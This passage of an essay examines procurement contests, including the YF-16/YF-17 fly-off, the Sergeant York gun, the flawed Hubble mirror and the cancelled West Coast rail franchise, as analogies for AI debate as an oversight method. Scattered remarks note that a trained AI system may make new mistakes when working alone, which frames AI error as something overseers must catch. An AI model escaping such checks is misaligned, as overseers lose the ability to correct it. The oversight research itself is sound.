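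The choice would have been less clear if the Air Force had relied on its pilots' impressions. Rider said the pilots all agreed on which aircraft was better for the mission, but not on which was better to fly. The YF-16 needed attention all the way to the ground, while he called the YF-17 "a piece of cake". One Air Force pilot criticised the YF-16's control stick so often that General Dynamics doubted he could judge the aircraft fairly, and a general replaced him. Rider suspected that Northrop's pilots saved their frankest comments for private debriefings at the company's plant. Instrument measurements made it less important whose opinions the Air Force heard.

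Much of this evidence comes from people who worked on the tests and recalled them proudly some forty years later, and Rider was judging the fairness of a test he had run himself. Northrop had some reason to complain. Its first prototype did not fly until June 1974, and by the end of that month the YF-16s had made 102 flights. The Air Force then shortened the schedule, so Northrop did not get the full year of development it had expected. Rider brought in tanker aircraft to help it catch up, and on some days they refuelled the YF-17s 12 to 15 times. More time might have let Northrop fix the lag in the YF-17's flight controls, but it probably would have done less to fix the aircraft's excessive fuel use.

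### The Navy prefers the loser

In May 1975 the Navy chose a derivative of the YF-17, which became the F/A-18 Hornet. The Air Force contest was for a pure air-to-air fighter, but the Navy needed a plane that could operate from aircraft carriers. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *June 9, 1974* also describes the Navy's version as a combined fighter and light attack plane. Cost was another factor. Papers in the Department of Defense's *Lightweight Fighter* (1974) file show that before the Air Force announced its winner, officials were already looking for a cheaper Navy fighter and a way to buy one that complied with the intent of Congress.

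The usual explanation for the Navy's choice is that it wanted a second engine for flying over water and thought Northrop's YF-17 easier to adapt to carriers and attack missions. The flight tests are consistent with this. The YF-17's engines were almost trouble-free, while the YF-16's only engine stuck at idle five or six times. When this happened to Rider, he landed on a dry lakebed, which a pilot over the Pacific could not do. The YF-17 also handled well at low speed, and its pilots never lost control of it at steep angles. The YF-16 tended to stay airborne at its intended touchdown speed.

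These strengths did not help the YF-17 complete the Combat Relevant Tasks. The two services could agree on all the test results and still prefer different aircraft, and neither choice looks like a mistake. Scrogham counts 4,535 F-16s bought by the United States and 26 other countries, and 2,107 F/A-18s.

Measurement can therefore replace a judge's opinion about what a product does, but someone still has to decide what matters. The rules of Go define what it means to win, while a buyer has to write that rule. Similarly, two AI debaters asked "which of these aircraft is better?" could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer, because the question doesn't say how much a second engine is worth. The judge would have to decide that, or the question would have to specify it.

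### The Army's shoot-off

In the late 1970s the Army wanted a gun to protect its forces near the front line from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It called the programme Division Air Defense, or DIVAD, and later named the gun the Sergeant York. The main official account of the programme is *Sergeant York* (1986) by GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

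In January 1978 the Army gave Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics contracts worth about $43 million each to build prototypes. To save time, it required both firms to mount existing radars and guns on an existing tank chassis. It set 12 firm requirements and let the firms trade 43 others against cost. The Army deliberately limited its oversight to a two-day review at each firm every quarter and otherwise relied on the firms' own reports.

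The prototypes were less developed than the Army expected when it came to test them in June 1980. It cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration, and the competitive test, the shoot-off, finished about two months late. Both guns had many shortcomings. GAO had recommended in January 1980 that the Army develop both further before choosing one, but the Army awarded the contract to Ford in May 1981.

Critics have claimed that Ford lost the shoot-off. The military history website Weapons and Warfare cites an unnamed Pentagon report that General Dynamics shot down 15 helicopters and Ford only eight. It adds that Ford's longest hit was at just over half the range of its rival's. If this is true, the Army tested both guns and then chose the one that scored worse.

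The Army's reasons for choosing Ford are only partly clear. Bell (1983), in *Competition as an Acquisition Strategy*, a study for the Pentagon, says that performance and cost were the most important criteria and carried equal weight, so the gun that shot better would not automatically win. He also says that the shells from Ford's 40 mm gun could explode near a target instead of having to strike it, which improved accuracy at long range and reduced the number of rounds needed. Counting only direct hits would therefore understate the gun's performance. But given this long-range advantage, it is odd that its longest hit came at a much shorter range than its rival's.

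Neither Bell's account of the contest nor GAO's assessment gives the scores, so the figures of 15 and eight remain unconfirmed. In November 1984 Senator William Roth asked GAO to look into several aspects of the programme, including why the Army had picked Ford. That inquiry might have settled the matter, but after the cancellation GAO and his office agreed to concentrate on the Army's overall strategy instead. GAO said it was not questioning the Army's preference for Ford's prototype, only the decision to choose so early. The guns were so unfinished that even an accurate score would have been weak evidence about the weapon soldiers would eventually receive.

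The contest did control costs. Bell estimated that it saved 9.9 times what it cost to hold, the best result of the four weapons programmes he studied, and GAO later agreed that the Army had kept costs under control. While they were still competing, the firms had to commit to maximum prices for the first 276 guns, nearly half of the planned total. One would expect rivalry to control prices, because a buyer can easily check them. But the Army could not yet tell whether Ford's gun would work in battle.

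The fixed prices also made the program harder to stop. The Army had to take up each production option by a set date, whether or not the gun had passed its tests. GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982) concluded that a reliable assessment of the gun's potential was not yet possible. The Army ordered the first 50 that May, and officials kept defending the schedule partly because a delay would mean losing good prices.

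### Four readings of one test

By 1985 the arguments were about how to score the gun's tests. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported Ford's claim that the Sergeant York had destroyed six of seven high-performance aircraft and three of three helicopters in recent tests. Denny Smith, a congressman and critic of the programme, replied that an Army videotape showed far more than 18 passes by the targets. He said that each test used two guns and that several had two jets flying at once, which gave the guns four times as many chances. People could therefore agree on the number of aircraft hit and still disagree about how well the gun had done.

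The Army held its most realistic test between April and June 1985. It had decided in advance that, to pass, the new gun had to reduce the friendly force's losses from air attack by 27 to 36% compared with the older Vulcan gun. The Army ran 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each, and four offices then assessed the results.

| Who assessed the test | What they relied on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
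| The Army's experimentation centre | Mainly the 1,200 or more chances to engage an aircraft | The gun was ineffective |
| The Army's test and evaluation agency | The trials, leaving out those in which the aircraft posed no threat | The gun met the performance criteria but was too often out of service |
| The Office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | The gun was significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
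| The Pentagon's test office | The same data as the Army | The gun was better than the Vulcan but did not protect the force adequately |

The Defense Department told GAO that the Army's assessments were stages of one process and that the last drew on more complete results. That may explain why the Army's view improved, but not why the Pentagon's testers disagreed with it. Congress had created the testers' office in 1983, and it answered to the Secretary of Defense, not to the Army. The Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, accepted its conclusion and cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered about 65 of the more than 600 planned. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted him as saying, "The system didn't work well enough." The Los Angeles Times (1989) put the final cost at $1.445 billion.

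The Sergeant York had met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested, and Ford had guaranteed to fix the rest at no extra charge, but the guarantee did not cover performance in battle. In the realistic trials, helicopters could stay beyond the gun's range and still fire on the troops it was meant to protect. The helicopters were closer to a Go opponent than anything the prototypes had faced in 1980, because they could exploit a weakness once they found it. The Army had asked both firms for a gun, so neither could have gained by pointing out that helicopters might outrange one.

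### Whether testing replaces expertise

The contest supplied the knowledge of how to design an unstable aircraft that a pilot could fly, so the Air Force did not need to have it. A buyer who had tried to specify every detail might never have got the YF-16. But the Air Force needed a great deal of other knowledge to run the contest. Boyd and Christie's theory had shown which qualities to measure. All the Air Force pilots had flown in combat, and half of them had graduated from its test pilot school. Rider's team planned the 300 hours flight by flight with the two firms. The engineers agreed on common methods of analysis with both firms so that the results would be comparable.

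Interpreting the results also took skill. The engineers installed a navigation system from a Boeing 747 to measure the aircraft's movements. Because tankers refuelled the prototypes between manoeuvres, the team couldn't always judge an aircraft by how much fuel it had left at the end, so it used a computer simulation to help work out how each would do on the whole mission. The senior officials received something much more like the score of a Go game. Rider and Johnston had five minutes each to brief them.

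I would count this as a useful but partial substitution. Knowing how to measure a turn is different from knowing how to design an aircraft that turns well, and testers don't have to relearn how to measure a turn for each new design. The same test centre was working on seven fighter and attack programmes at about that time. Debate needs this kind of advantage. But the buyer has to have the testing skill before the contest begins, and the people who hold it should not have a stake in the result.

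The Army made little use of this skill. It kept its project office small, restricted information about the prototypes to a few officials and put off realistic tests until production was under way. GAO could not determine how much of the failure was due to these decisions and how much to the difficulty of making the gun work. Better testing might not have produced a good gun, but it would probably have led the Army to abandon the project sooner.

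The type of product also seems to matter. The Army used a similar strategy to buy the Multiple Launch Rocket System and had it in service in just over six years. GAO noted that the launcher didn't need a radar or have to hit moving targets, and that the Army had scheduled a final operational test before full production. The Army could learn more from a short contest between prototypes when the weapon was simple, and the later test gave it a chance to find problems the contest hadn't revealed.

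Rivals could also help design the tests. General Dynamics had spent more than two years on the same problem as Ford and might have known which conditions would give Ford's gun the most trouble. The Army had no procedure for asking General Dynamics, and it restricted access to information about each firm's work, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to make a protest by the loser less likely. In an AI debate about whether a piece of software works, each debater could propose an input it expects its opponent's program to fail on, and the judge would only have to run the program on that input.

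## The Hubble telescope mirror: a losing bid that offered an independent check

In 1977 NASA, the US space agency, was buying the optics for what became the Hubble Space Telescope, and a losing bidder offered it the kind of test that the Army never asked General Dynamics to design. Eastman Kodak, which bid together with another optics firm, Itek, proposed that each firm make a main mirror, so that one firm's measurements could expose a mistake in the other's. NASA chose the other bidder, Perkin-Elmer, an optics company in Connecticut whose plan relied on a single instrument. That instrument had a fault, and in April 1990 the telescope went into orbit with a main mirror of the wrong shape.

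Kodak could not have pointed out the mirror's flaw during the 1977 contest, because the flaw did not exist until about three years later. A rival could only offer a way to catch such a mistake if somebody made one, and NASA had to decide what that was worth.

### What each firm offered

After the launch, NASA released the bid documents in response to a freedom of information request. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Higher Hubble Bid Offered Mirror Test* that Perkin-Elmer had bid $64.28 million and Kodak $99.79 million. Under Kodak's plan, Itek would make an identical mirror at another plant, and the two firms could check the shape with their different testing systems. NASA's *Not Yet Imagined* (2023), a history of the telescope's operations, puts Perkin-Elmer's bid at $70 million but gives the same gap of $35.5 million.

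Kodak also planned an end-to-end test, which passes light through the whole assembled telescope. NASA's deputy administrator, James Thompson, confirmed this at a Senate hearing in July 1990, according to the Roanoke Times' *Other Hubble Bidder Would Have Tested Mirrors, NASA Says* (1990).

| | Perkin-Elmer | Kodak with Itek |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $64.28 million | $99.79 million |
| Polishing | New computer-controlled method | Traditional methods |
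| Check on the mirror's shape | One instrument | A second mirror, tested with a different system |
| Test of the assembled telescope | None | Included |

The best evidence for NASA's reasons is the evaluation its officials wrote at the time, quoted in *The Hubble Space Telescope*, a chapter of *Power to Explore* by Dunar and Waring (1999). The evaluators called the fine guidance sensor, which locks the telescope onto its target, the "single most significant technical discriminator". The telescope had to be steady enough to stay aimed at a dime in Boston from Washington. They thought Perkin-Elmer's sensor was simpler, more flexible and cheaper than its competitors', and also liked the firm's lower overall cost. This was a sensible basis for a decision, since a telescope that can't hold its target is useless. *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, by Rodney, reports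 that the sensors later worked as designed in orbit.

The evaluators wrote that their "only concern" about Perkin-Elmer's approach was its untried method of polishing. The polishing turned out to be excellent, and the fault lay in the measuring. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) is usually called the Allen report, after Lew Allen, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who chaired the investigating board. The board found that NASA had doubts about the traditional type of measuring instrument. Perkin-Elmer had designed a new one that addressed some of those doubts, which helped it win the contract, but this new instrument misled the polishers.

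Allen's board also attributed the award partly to Perkin-Elmer's successful 1.5-metre trial mirror. But Dunar and Waring describe the firm as still struggling to polish a mirror of that size in 1978 and 1979, so NASA may have been judging unfinished work.

### How the mirror came out wrong

The main mirror is 2.4 metres across, and its curve differs slightly from that of a sphere. Opticians can test a spherical mirror easily, but it gives poor images. To test other curves, they shine light through a device called a null corrector, which makes a mirror of exactly the right shape look spherical. The returning light forms a pattern of bright and dark lines, and straight lines mean the mirror matches the corrector. The opticians polish and retest the mirror until the lines are straight.

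The null corrector therefore acts as a template. If its optics are in the wrong place, the polishers will polish the mirror to a matching wrong shape, and the lines will still look perfect.

Perkin-Elmer's device, a reflective null corrector, had two small mirrors and a lens. The spacing between them had to be correct to within 10 micrometres. Allen's board worked out how the lens probably came to be in the wrong place:

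1. Technicians positioned the lens with a metal rod of known length. They located the end of the rod by reflecting a beam of light off it.
2. A cap with a small hole covered that end, to keep the beam centred. The cap had a non-reflecting coating, but some of it had broken away beside the hole.
3. The beam reflected off the bare patch on the cap instead of the end of the rod, which put the measurement out by 1.3 mm.
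4. The lens would not move as far as the measurement seemed to require, so the technicians inserted spacers to make room. NASA's history says that these were three ordinary household washers, which they had flattened.

The spacing was now wrong by 130 times the permitted error. The board could not find records to prove this sequence of events, but when it re-enacted the measurement in 1990, it found the mistake easy to make. The spacing error itself is beyond doubt, because the null corrector was still at the top of Perkin-Elmer's test tower and the board measured the lens position in two different ways.

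Perkin-Elmer finished polishing the mirror in April 1981. It matched its template better than the contract required, but its actual shape was wrong by ten times the specified tolerance. The telescope was supposed to concentrate 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but it spread that light over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds.

### The tests that disagreed

Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that showed the error. One, the inverse null corrector, imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror. Technicians placed it under the main null corrector to check the alignment, and the interference lines should have been straight. The lines were distorted in the laboratory and each time the technicians used the inverse null corrector before testing the mirror, but the staff blamed that instrument for the distortion.

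The other was a refractive null corrector, a more traditional device made only of lenses. In May 1981 the staff used it to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror, and this test also showed distortion. They dismissed the result because the device was less precise than the main one.

They were right about the precision. Perkin-Elmer wanted an accuracy of 0.01 wavelengths of light, which it believed only the reflective device could achieve. In 1990 the board found that the refractive device was accurate to 0.02 wavelengths and the inverse one to 0.14. But the error in the mirror was about 0.4 wavelengths, so although neither device could have certified that the mirror was good enough, both could show that something was badly wrong.

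The staff called the main device "certified" and the other two "uncertified", but the board could find no definition of these terms and no record of the certification. NASA's history cites a report by the agency's inspector general, who found that Perkin-Elmer had claimed in a document to have recertified the device when it had not.

The conflicting results deeply worried some people in the division that made the mirror. They raised the matter with the head of measurement and the division's manager, but it went no further. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple tests for a gross error, but nobody acted on the advice. After the polishing, Perkin-Elmer abandoned the final review of the data and reassigned the team to save money.

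NASA had little chance of noticing the flaw itself. According to the agency's history, only three NASA employees oversaw the work on the mirror. Neither NASA's quality inspectors nor the firm's had training in optics. A NASA inspector who knew about the change to the null corrector accepted the staff's assurance that it didn't matter. The inspector had to take this on trust, much as weaker judges in some AI debate experiments treat a critic's objection as testimony.

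Both NASA histories partly blame military secrecy, because Perkin-Elmer also built spy satellites and the Pentagon wanted few outsiders in the company's plants. Allen's board gave secrecy less weight. It found that NASA had renegotiated the restriction, and that Perkin-Elmer's own managers, with the agreement of NASA's project office, had kept inspectors out of the measurement area. The board's more basic criticism was that Perkin-Elmer had proposed to rely entirely on one instrument, and NASA had accepted this without seeing how easily a simple mistake could go undetected.

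At the press conference, Allen called NASA "100%" to blame for failing to supervise the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Tests That Found Hubble Flaw Ignored, Probe Finds*. He also thought NASA had been entitled to expect better from a firm with Perkin-Elmer's experience.

### A rival working for the winner

NASA considered the main mirror so difficult to make that it directed Perkin-Elmer to hire Kodak to make a backup. Kodak used traditional polishing and two null correctors of its own, one reflective and one refractive. It finished the backup in 1980, and the backup did not have the flaw, according to NASA's *Hubble Space Telescope stand-in gets starring role* (2001). Allen's board had "every reason to believe" that the backup's shape was correct. One of the six board members was a retired Kodak vice president, but the conclusion doesn't depend on his word, since two different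 types of instrument agreed about the mirror.

So the two suppliers were not prone to the same error, unlike the builders of the Littoral Combat Ship, who later answered the same flawed requirement. NASA had bought most of what Kodak offered in 1977, but it kept the second mirror as a spare and did not use it to check the first.

NASA was supposed to review the two mirrors' final specifications and choose the better one for the telescope. But each firm had checked its mirror against its own template, and both matched to within 0.014 wavelengths, so they looked equally good. Measuring one firm's mirror with the other's instrument would have revealed the problem, and an official could have seen that the results disagreed without understanding optics. Someone proposed testing Perkin-Elmer's mirror with Kodak's null corrector, but Perkin-Elmer's managers rejected the idea.

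Kodak was in no position to insist on a check, because it was now a subcontractor to the firm it would have been criticising and could no longer win the main contract by finding a fault. The board described a highly competitive relationship in which the two firms exchanged little technical experience. Competition had given Kodak a reason to offer a check before the award, but afterwards it gave both firms a reason to keep their methods to themselves.

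NASA also weakened its own position. By the end of 1980 it had decided to stop work on the backup mirror to save money, months before Perkin-Elmer finished polishing. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre in charge of the telescope, later called Perkin-Elmer "the least responsive contractor we've ever dealt with". According to Dunar and Waring, he thought the firm didn't worry about losing the project because NASA had nowhere else to take it. NASA tried using the contract's financial clauses, but the penalties for delays and overspending were smaller than the rewards for technical excellence.

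The outcome might have been different if a rival had still been competing in 1981. Suppose two debaters, both able to see all the test results, had argued over whether the mirror was the right shape. One would have pointed to the distorted lines as evidence that it was wrong. The other would have blamed the inverse and refractive null correctors for the distortion, and the judge could have settled the dispute by borrowing Kodak's null corrector. The judge would have needed the authority to order that test, but very little knowledge of optics.

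For AI debate, this is a reason to keep an opponent involved after training. A system that learned to answer well in debates may still make a new mistake when it works alone, as Perkin-Elmer did in 1980 after winning the contract in 1977. In further debates on its later work, an opponent could challenge errors that did not exist when the judge first approved the system.

Legal penalties can give a contractor some reason to be open once its rivals have gone. Physics Today reported that NASA's inspector general found evidence that Perkin-Elmer had withheld significant information. The Justice Department claimed that Perkin-Elmer and Hughes, which had bought Perkin-Elmer's optics division, knew or should have known about the defect. Both agreed to pay the government, although Hughes called its agreement a goodwill gesture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes, Perkin-Elmer to Pay U.S.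 for Hubble Telescope Flaw*. In the theory of disclosure, sellers reveal more when concealment is penalized. Here the agreements came years after the telescope was in orbit, and the aerospace industry complained that the government was trying to make firms liable for honest errors.

### What the check was worth

Whether Kodak's bid was worth an extra $35.5 million in 1977 depended partly on how likely a serious mistake was and whether anyone could repair it. The Los Angeles Times put the cost of the telescope at $1.5 billion and the planned repair at $50 million. Assume the extra money bought only protection against a fault. If astronauts could repair the fault for $50 million, the protection was worth paying for if the chance of the fault was above about 70%. If the fault would make the whole telescope worthless, a chance of about 2.4% was enough. This rough calculation ignores inflation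 and the other differences between the bids.

Allen's board noted that telescopes of Hubble's type had a history of this flaw, and that members of Perkin-Elmer's technical advisory group knew it. A buyer with that knowledge would have had good reason to ask what would happen if the only instrument was wrong. Kodak might have asked on NASA's behalf if it had been able to read Perkin-Elmer's proposal and reply to it, as a debater can.

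The contest arguably worked. It gave NASA a priced offer of a second mirror and an end-to-end test, neither of which NASA might have considered if it had simply negotiated with Perkin-Elmer. But NASA also had good reasons to prefer Perkin-Elmer's guidance sensor. The better check and the better sensor came from different bidders, and a buyer usually has to accept a bid as a whole.

Cost may explain much of the rest. Congress had nearly refused to fund the telescope, and NASA had already reduced the mirror from 3 to 2.4 metres, partly to save money. An end-to-end test to the required accuracy would have needed extra mirrors as large as the telescope's own, and the board estimated it would have cost about as much as the optical assembly. Even a well-informed buyer might have refused to pay for that test.

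Competition on price may even have contributed to the flaw. Perkin-Elmer's contract eventually cost $451 million, seven times its bid. NASA's history quotes two Hartford Courant reporters, who concluded that the firm had underbid and so had no flexibility from the start. When NASA refused its requests for more money, the firm cut back on testing and rushed its staff. NASA could easily see which bid was lower, but judging whether that bid was realistic was much harder.

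Cost is a weaker explanation for the failure to make the cheap comparisons. By 1981 Kodak's mirror and both firms' instruments existed, and Perkin-Elmer had conflicting results from its own instruments. A much simpler end-to-end test could also have found an error this large. Allen's board concluded that the project's managers had ignored the advice to run simple tests mainly because they did not believe a gross error was a realistic risk, and only secondarily because of cost and schedule. The consultants whose findings Rodney published thought cross-checking the null correctors would have shown discrepancies "too large to ignore".

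Hiring more experts might not have solved this, because Perkin-Elmer already had very capable optical scientists. They had designed the mirror and its test equipment, but they worked outside the division that used their designs. The board thought that if the designer of the null correctors had been following the tests, the firm would probably have taken the warnings seriously.

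## The West Coast rail franchise: a losing bidder exposes the buyer's mistake

After NASA chose Perkin-Elmer, Kodak became a subcontractor to the firm it might have criticised. The losing bidder for Britain's West Coast rail franchise instead took the buyer to court. On 15 August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would run the trains from London to Manchester, Liverpool and Glasgow for at least 13 years. Virgin, which had run them since 1997, came second and began legal proceedings on 28 August, a day before the Department was due to sign the contract. On 3 October the Department cancelled the award and the whole competition because it had found its own mistakes while preparing its defence.

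This was a less clear success for rivalry than it looks. Virgin's main complaint was that FirstGroup could never pay what it had promised, but the award was cancelled because of how the Department had calculated a loan, using a model that Virgin had never seen.

### Why the Department wanted a loan

A rail operator keeps the money from ticket sales, and on a profitable line it pays the government an agreed premium each year. The Department planned to pick the winner mainly by the total premium, counting later payments for less. According to *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, FirstGroup offered £5.5 billion, £600 million more than Virgin. Virgin scored slightly higher for deliverability, 64.5 against 60.9, but that score would have counted only if the premiums had differed by no more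 than £200 million.

A bidder risks little by promising large payments if it can walk away. Rail companies set up a separate company with very little capital for each franchise, and the government can recover only a limited amount from the parent. An operator could therefore offer huge payments for the later years, make a profit in the early ones and then default. National Express's franchise on the East Coast line had already collapsed.

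In earlier contests the Department had marked down the premiums of risky bids before ranking them. This time it ranked the premiums more or less as the bidders offered them, and used its view of the risks only to decide how large a "subordinated loan facility" each parent company had to provide. This was a loan to cover the operator's losses, backed by a third-party guarantee, and was therefore one of the Department's main protections against an overoptimistic bid.

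### How officials were supposed to set the loan

The Department issued its invitation to tender in January 2012 without having settled how to calculate the loan. It had no time to build a tool for the purpose, so officials used a computer model they had developed for a scheme to compensate operators if the economy grew more slowly than forecast. The model contained 500 possible paths for the British economy and estimated how often an operator would default. In guidance sent to bidders on 24 February, the Department described the following procedure:

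1. Officials and their technical advisers, the firm Atkins, would adjust each bidder's revenue and cost forecasts to what they thought realistic.
2. They would run the adjusted forecasts through the 500 scenarios.
3. If the operator defaulted too often, they would add a loan and keep increasing it until the default rate was acceptable. The limit, which the guidance did not state, was 4.4%, or 22 scenarios out of 500.
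4. The bidder's parent would have to commit that amount or leave the contest.

The Department for Transport would not let bidders see the model. According to its *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), officials knew that bidders might challenge a model built for internal use, and in March senior officials decided that withholding it was worth the legal risk. Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry, was chief executive of Centrica and a non-executive member of the Department's board, so he was not a complete outsider. But the auditors worked from the same evidence and agreed with him on the main points.

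Bidders received a one-page table called the "ready reckoner" instead of the model. Suppose a bidder expected a 5% profit margin, and officials then cut its forecasts by £300 million, mostly towards the end of the franchise. The table allowed £70 million of this without a loan and required a loan of 60% of the remaining £230 million, which is £138 million. But the bidder could not know the £300 million figure in advance, because officials would adjust the forecasts only after receiving the bids. Laidlaw found that this left bidders unsure whether to aim for a higher profit margin or volunteer a larger loan.

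### Two mistakes in using the model

The first mistake concerned inflation. The model converted its inputs into 2010 prices and its results were in the same prices, but officials read them as ordinary cash amounts. A loan has to cover losses at the prices of the year they happen. At 3% inflation, for example, a loss of £100 million in 2010 prices would be about £156 million in 2025.

According to the National Audit Office, the ready reckoner gave a figure of £252 million for FirstGroup's loan. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) later corrected for inflation and got about £355 million. PwC used the full model instead of the ready reckoner, which may explain a little of the gap, but the audit office thought the difference between the two methods was much smaller than the inflation error.

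Officials were also inconsistent about how strongly rail revenue follows the economy. Their model assumed that a 1% fall in national income would reduce revenue by about 1.4%, but they told bidders they would use 1.8% when adjusting forecasts. The accountants Ernst & Young, working for Laidlaw, found that using 1.8% throughout would have made some loans two to three times larger. With the loans the Department requested, operators might have defaulted in about 30% of scenarios instead of 4.4%.

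That does not prove the loans should have been so large. The 1.4 came from newer guidance, which the Department formally adopted in August 2012, and the auditors declined to say what the right loan would have been. But the Department's model did not match what it had told bidders, and it had no record that anyone had audited the model.

### The committee changes the figures

On about 20 June the Department told the two leading bidders roughly what loans to expect, which for Virgin was £72 million. Two days later Atkins noticed that FirstGroup's forecast started from a higher level of passenger revenue than the Department's, which raised FirstGroup's forecast revenue in every later year. Atkins considered about two-thirds of the difference justified and advised officials to allow the same increase for every bidder. This made Virgin's forecast look safer, and its calculated loan fell to zero.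 FirstGroup's calculated loan rose because officials discounted the remaining third.

The contract award committee met on 27 June to settle the matter, and it followed neither result.

| | FirstGroup | Virgin |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from the ready reckoner | £252 million | None |
| The same, corrected for inflation | About £355 million | None |
| Loan the committee requested | £190 million | £40 million |

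Laidlaw interviewed all fourteen officials who attended the meeting, and they gave conflicting accounts of how they had reached the figures. One consideration was that a larger loan might drive FirstGroup out and leave a leading bidder with no loan at all. The officials also discussed whether every operator should put some money at risk, and whether it was odd to ask so much of one bidder and nothing of the other when the two bids carried similar risks for the first ten years.

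These were reasonable points to raise when designing a contest, but by June the Department had already told bidders the rules. None of the fourteen mentioned the February guidance. They relied on an older flow chart that gave them more discretion, and they received advice that they could use it. A majority vote among judges would not have helped, because all of them had overlooked the same document.

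Laidlaw concluded that the committee had treated the bidders inconsistently, reducing the loan for FirstGroup and increasing it for Virgin. He saw no evidence of deliberate bias against Virgin, although he had not been able to arrange a full search of officials' emails.

A partner at Eversheds, the Department's outside law firm, noticed the problem at the time. On 29 June she learned that the committee had used its discretion, and she told the project leader that she remembered the guidance requiring a model. On 2 July she sent him a copy and spoke to the Department's own lawyers, but nobody formally passed her concern to senior officials. Papers for the senior committee that approved the award, and later for the minister, falsely stated that officials had calculated the loan from the 500 scenarios to keep the risk of default at 4.4%.

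### What Virgin alleged

Virgin had objected to its provisional loan in June. On 23 July, after learning that it was losing, it made a larger complaint. Its founder, Sir Richard Branson, wrote to the Transport Secretary that he suspected FirstGroup of overbidding. A week later he told the Prime Minister that FirstGroup's bid was unsustainable. On 10 August Virgin sent the Department a report in which Europa Partners, a corporate finance firm, argued that the extra capital would probably not be enough to make a risky bid safe.

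Virgin knew the line better than anyone, but the rules did not give it access to FirstGroup's bid, so it was largely inferring from its own forecasts that nobody could afford to pay so much more. This inference had some support, because the two bids predicted similar revenue until 2016–17, when FirstGroup's forecast rose well above Virgin's because it expected many more passengers. But Atkins had also cut Virgin's forecast heavily, and it thought FirstGroup was partly right to start from a higher figure than the Department's. Virgin's higher deliverability score is weak evidence for its claim, because some of the Department's evaluators ran out of time and did not assess every plan as intended.

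FirstGroup never ran the franchise, so nobody found out whether it could have kept its promises. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *MPs have been laying into civil servants* said that events had "vindicated" Branson's concerns. That is true of one concern, since Virgin had complained repeatedly that the Department would not explain how it set the loan, and Laidlaw agreed that the explanation was inadequate. But correcting the loan would not have shown that FirstGroup's forecasts were wrong. It would have required FirstGroup's parent to commit more money, and the parent might have agreed. Laidlaw took no view on who would have won.

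Overbidding was a real danger, but a firm that accuses a rival of it may be no better at avoiding it. Virgin later held a minority share in an East Coast franchise run mainly by Stagecoach, its partner on the West Coast. Modern Railways' *Transport Committee report blames Stagecoach for franchise failure* reports that the venture failed in 2018 after using up £165 million of support from its parent companies.

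### How the mistake came to light

Several reviewers missed the problem before the award. In July the Major Projects Authority, a government body that checks large projects, spent three days reviewing the contest and gave it a green rating. The senior committee asked for more information on 31 July, received it two days later in a paper written by the project team, and approved the award. A deputy director read the Europa report and told the minister that it raised no significant new issue.

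Virgin's letters may have made a proper review less likely. Officials evaluated the bids under code names so that nobody could favour any company. The letters revealed who was winning, so the Transport Secretary handed the decision to a more junior minister, and the Department's top civil servant took no further part in it. The National Audit Office thought both could still have examined the process without making the decision.

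After Virgin sued, the Department had to prepare to justify its figures in court. It hired PwC to examine the loan calculation, and PwC's work revealed the inflation error. Public Finance's *West Coast rail deal errors ‘to cost taxpayers £50m’* also credits the discovery to the Department's preparations for the case. The Department cancelled the competition five weeks after Virgin went to court, so no judge ruled on Virgin's claim.

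Virgin did not find the inflation error and could hardly have done so without the model. Rivalry still exposed it, because Virgin stood to gain from reopening the decision and could make the buyer look again. The second of the four premises set out earlier, that at least one rival knows of the flaw, was unnecessary here. A rival needed only enough suspicion to sue, as long as somebody competent then checked the buyer's work.

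The Eversheds partner, by contrast, had identified a real breach of the rules within days, but she had no stake in the outcome and no power to delay it. She later told Laidlaw that she dropped the matter because she believed the Department would not reconsider. The Department's lawyers disputed that they had been so firm and said they would have acted if she had described the problem as serious.

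The Department might have found the mistake earlier if it had shared the model with the bidders, though not all of them would have had a reason to report it. A bidder that expected to need a large loan gained if the model made the loan too small. Virgin, whose bid seemed to need little or no loan, would have gained by pointing out that FirstGroup's loan should be larger.

### The Department's lost expertise

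The Department had recently lost many of the people who might have caught the error. It cut 502 posts in the year to April 2011 to save money, and between May 2010 and May 2011 the number of staff working directly on rail fell by 20 to 30%. It then added 18 franchising staff, but much of the experience had already gone. The director general for rail and the head of procurement had both left, and some experienced commercial managers had gone to work for the bidders. The Department had four permanent secretaries, its most senior civil servants, in two years.

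A reorganisation had also divided responsibility for rail franchising among three directors general, and no senior official oversaw the whole contest. The staff who built the model apparently thought someone else was responsible for checking whether its results made sense.

The Department had used outside financial advisers on most of its earlier franchises but hired none to evaluate these bids. Such advisers had accounted for 12% and 17% of its spending on consultants for two other rail purchases. The Department spent £1 million on outside advice for the West Coast, so hiring them at similar proportions would have added roughly £140,000 to £200,000.

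Hiring advisers might not have been enough, because some of the necessary knowledge was available to the Department months before the award and nobody with authority used it. The accountants Grant Thornton, whom the Department had hired for a narrower study, reported in March 2012. The National Audit Office says the loan their report suggested was closer to what a correct calculation would have produced, but the auditors could not tell what use, if any, the Department made of the report. An internal paper, probably from January, had also warned that the risk of default would rise if revenue followed the economy more closely than the model assumed.

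The contest cost the Department £1.9 million to run, £0.9 million of it for staff and the rest for outside advice. Preparing the legal defence cost £2.7 million, and the reviews that followed cost £4.3 million. In UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013), Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million "at the very least".

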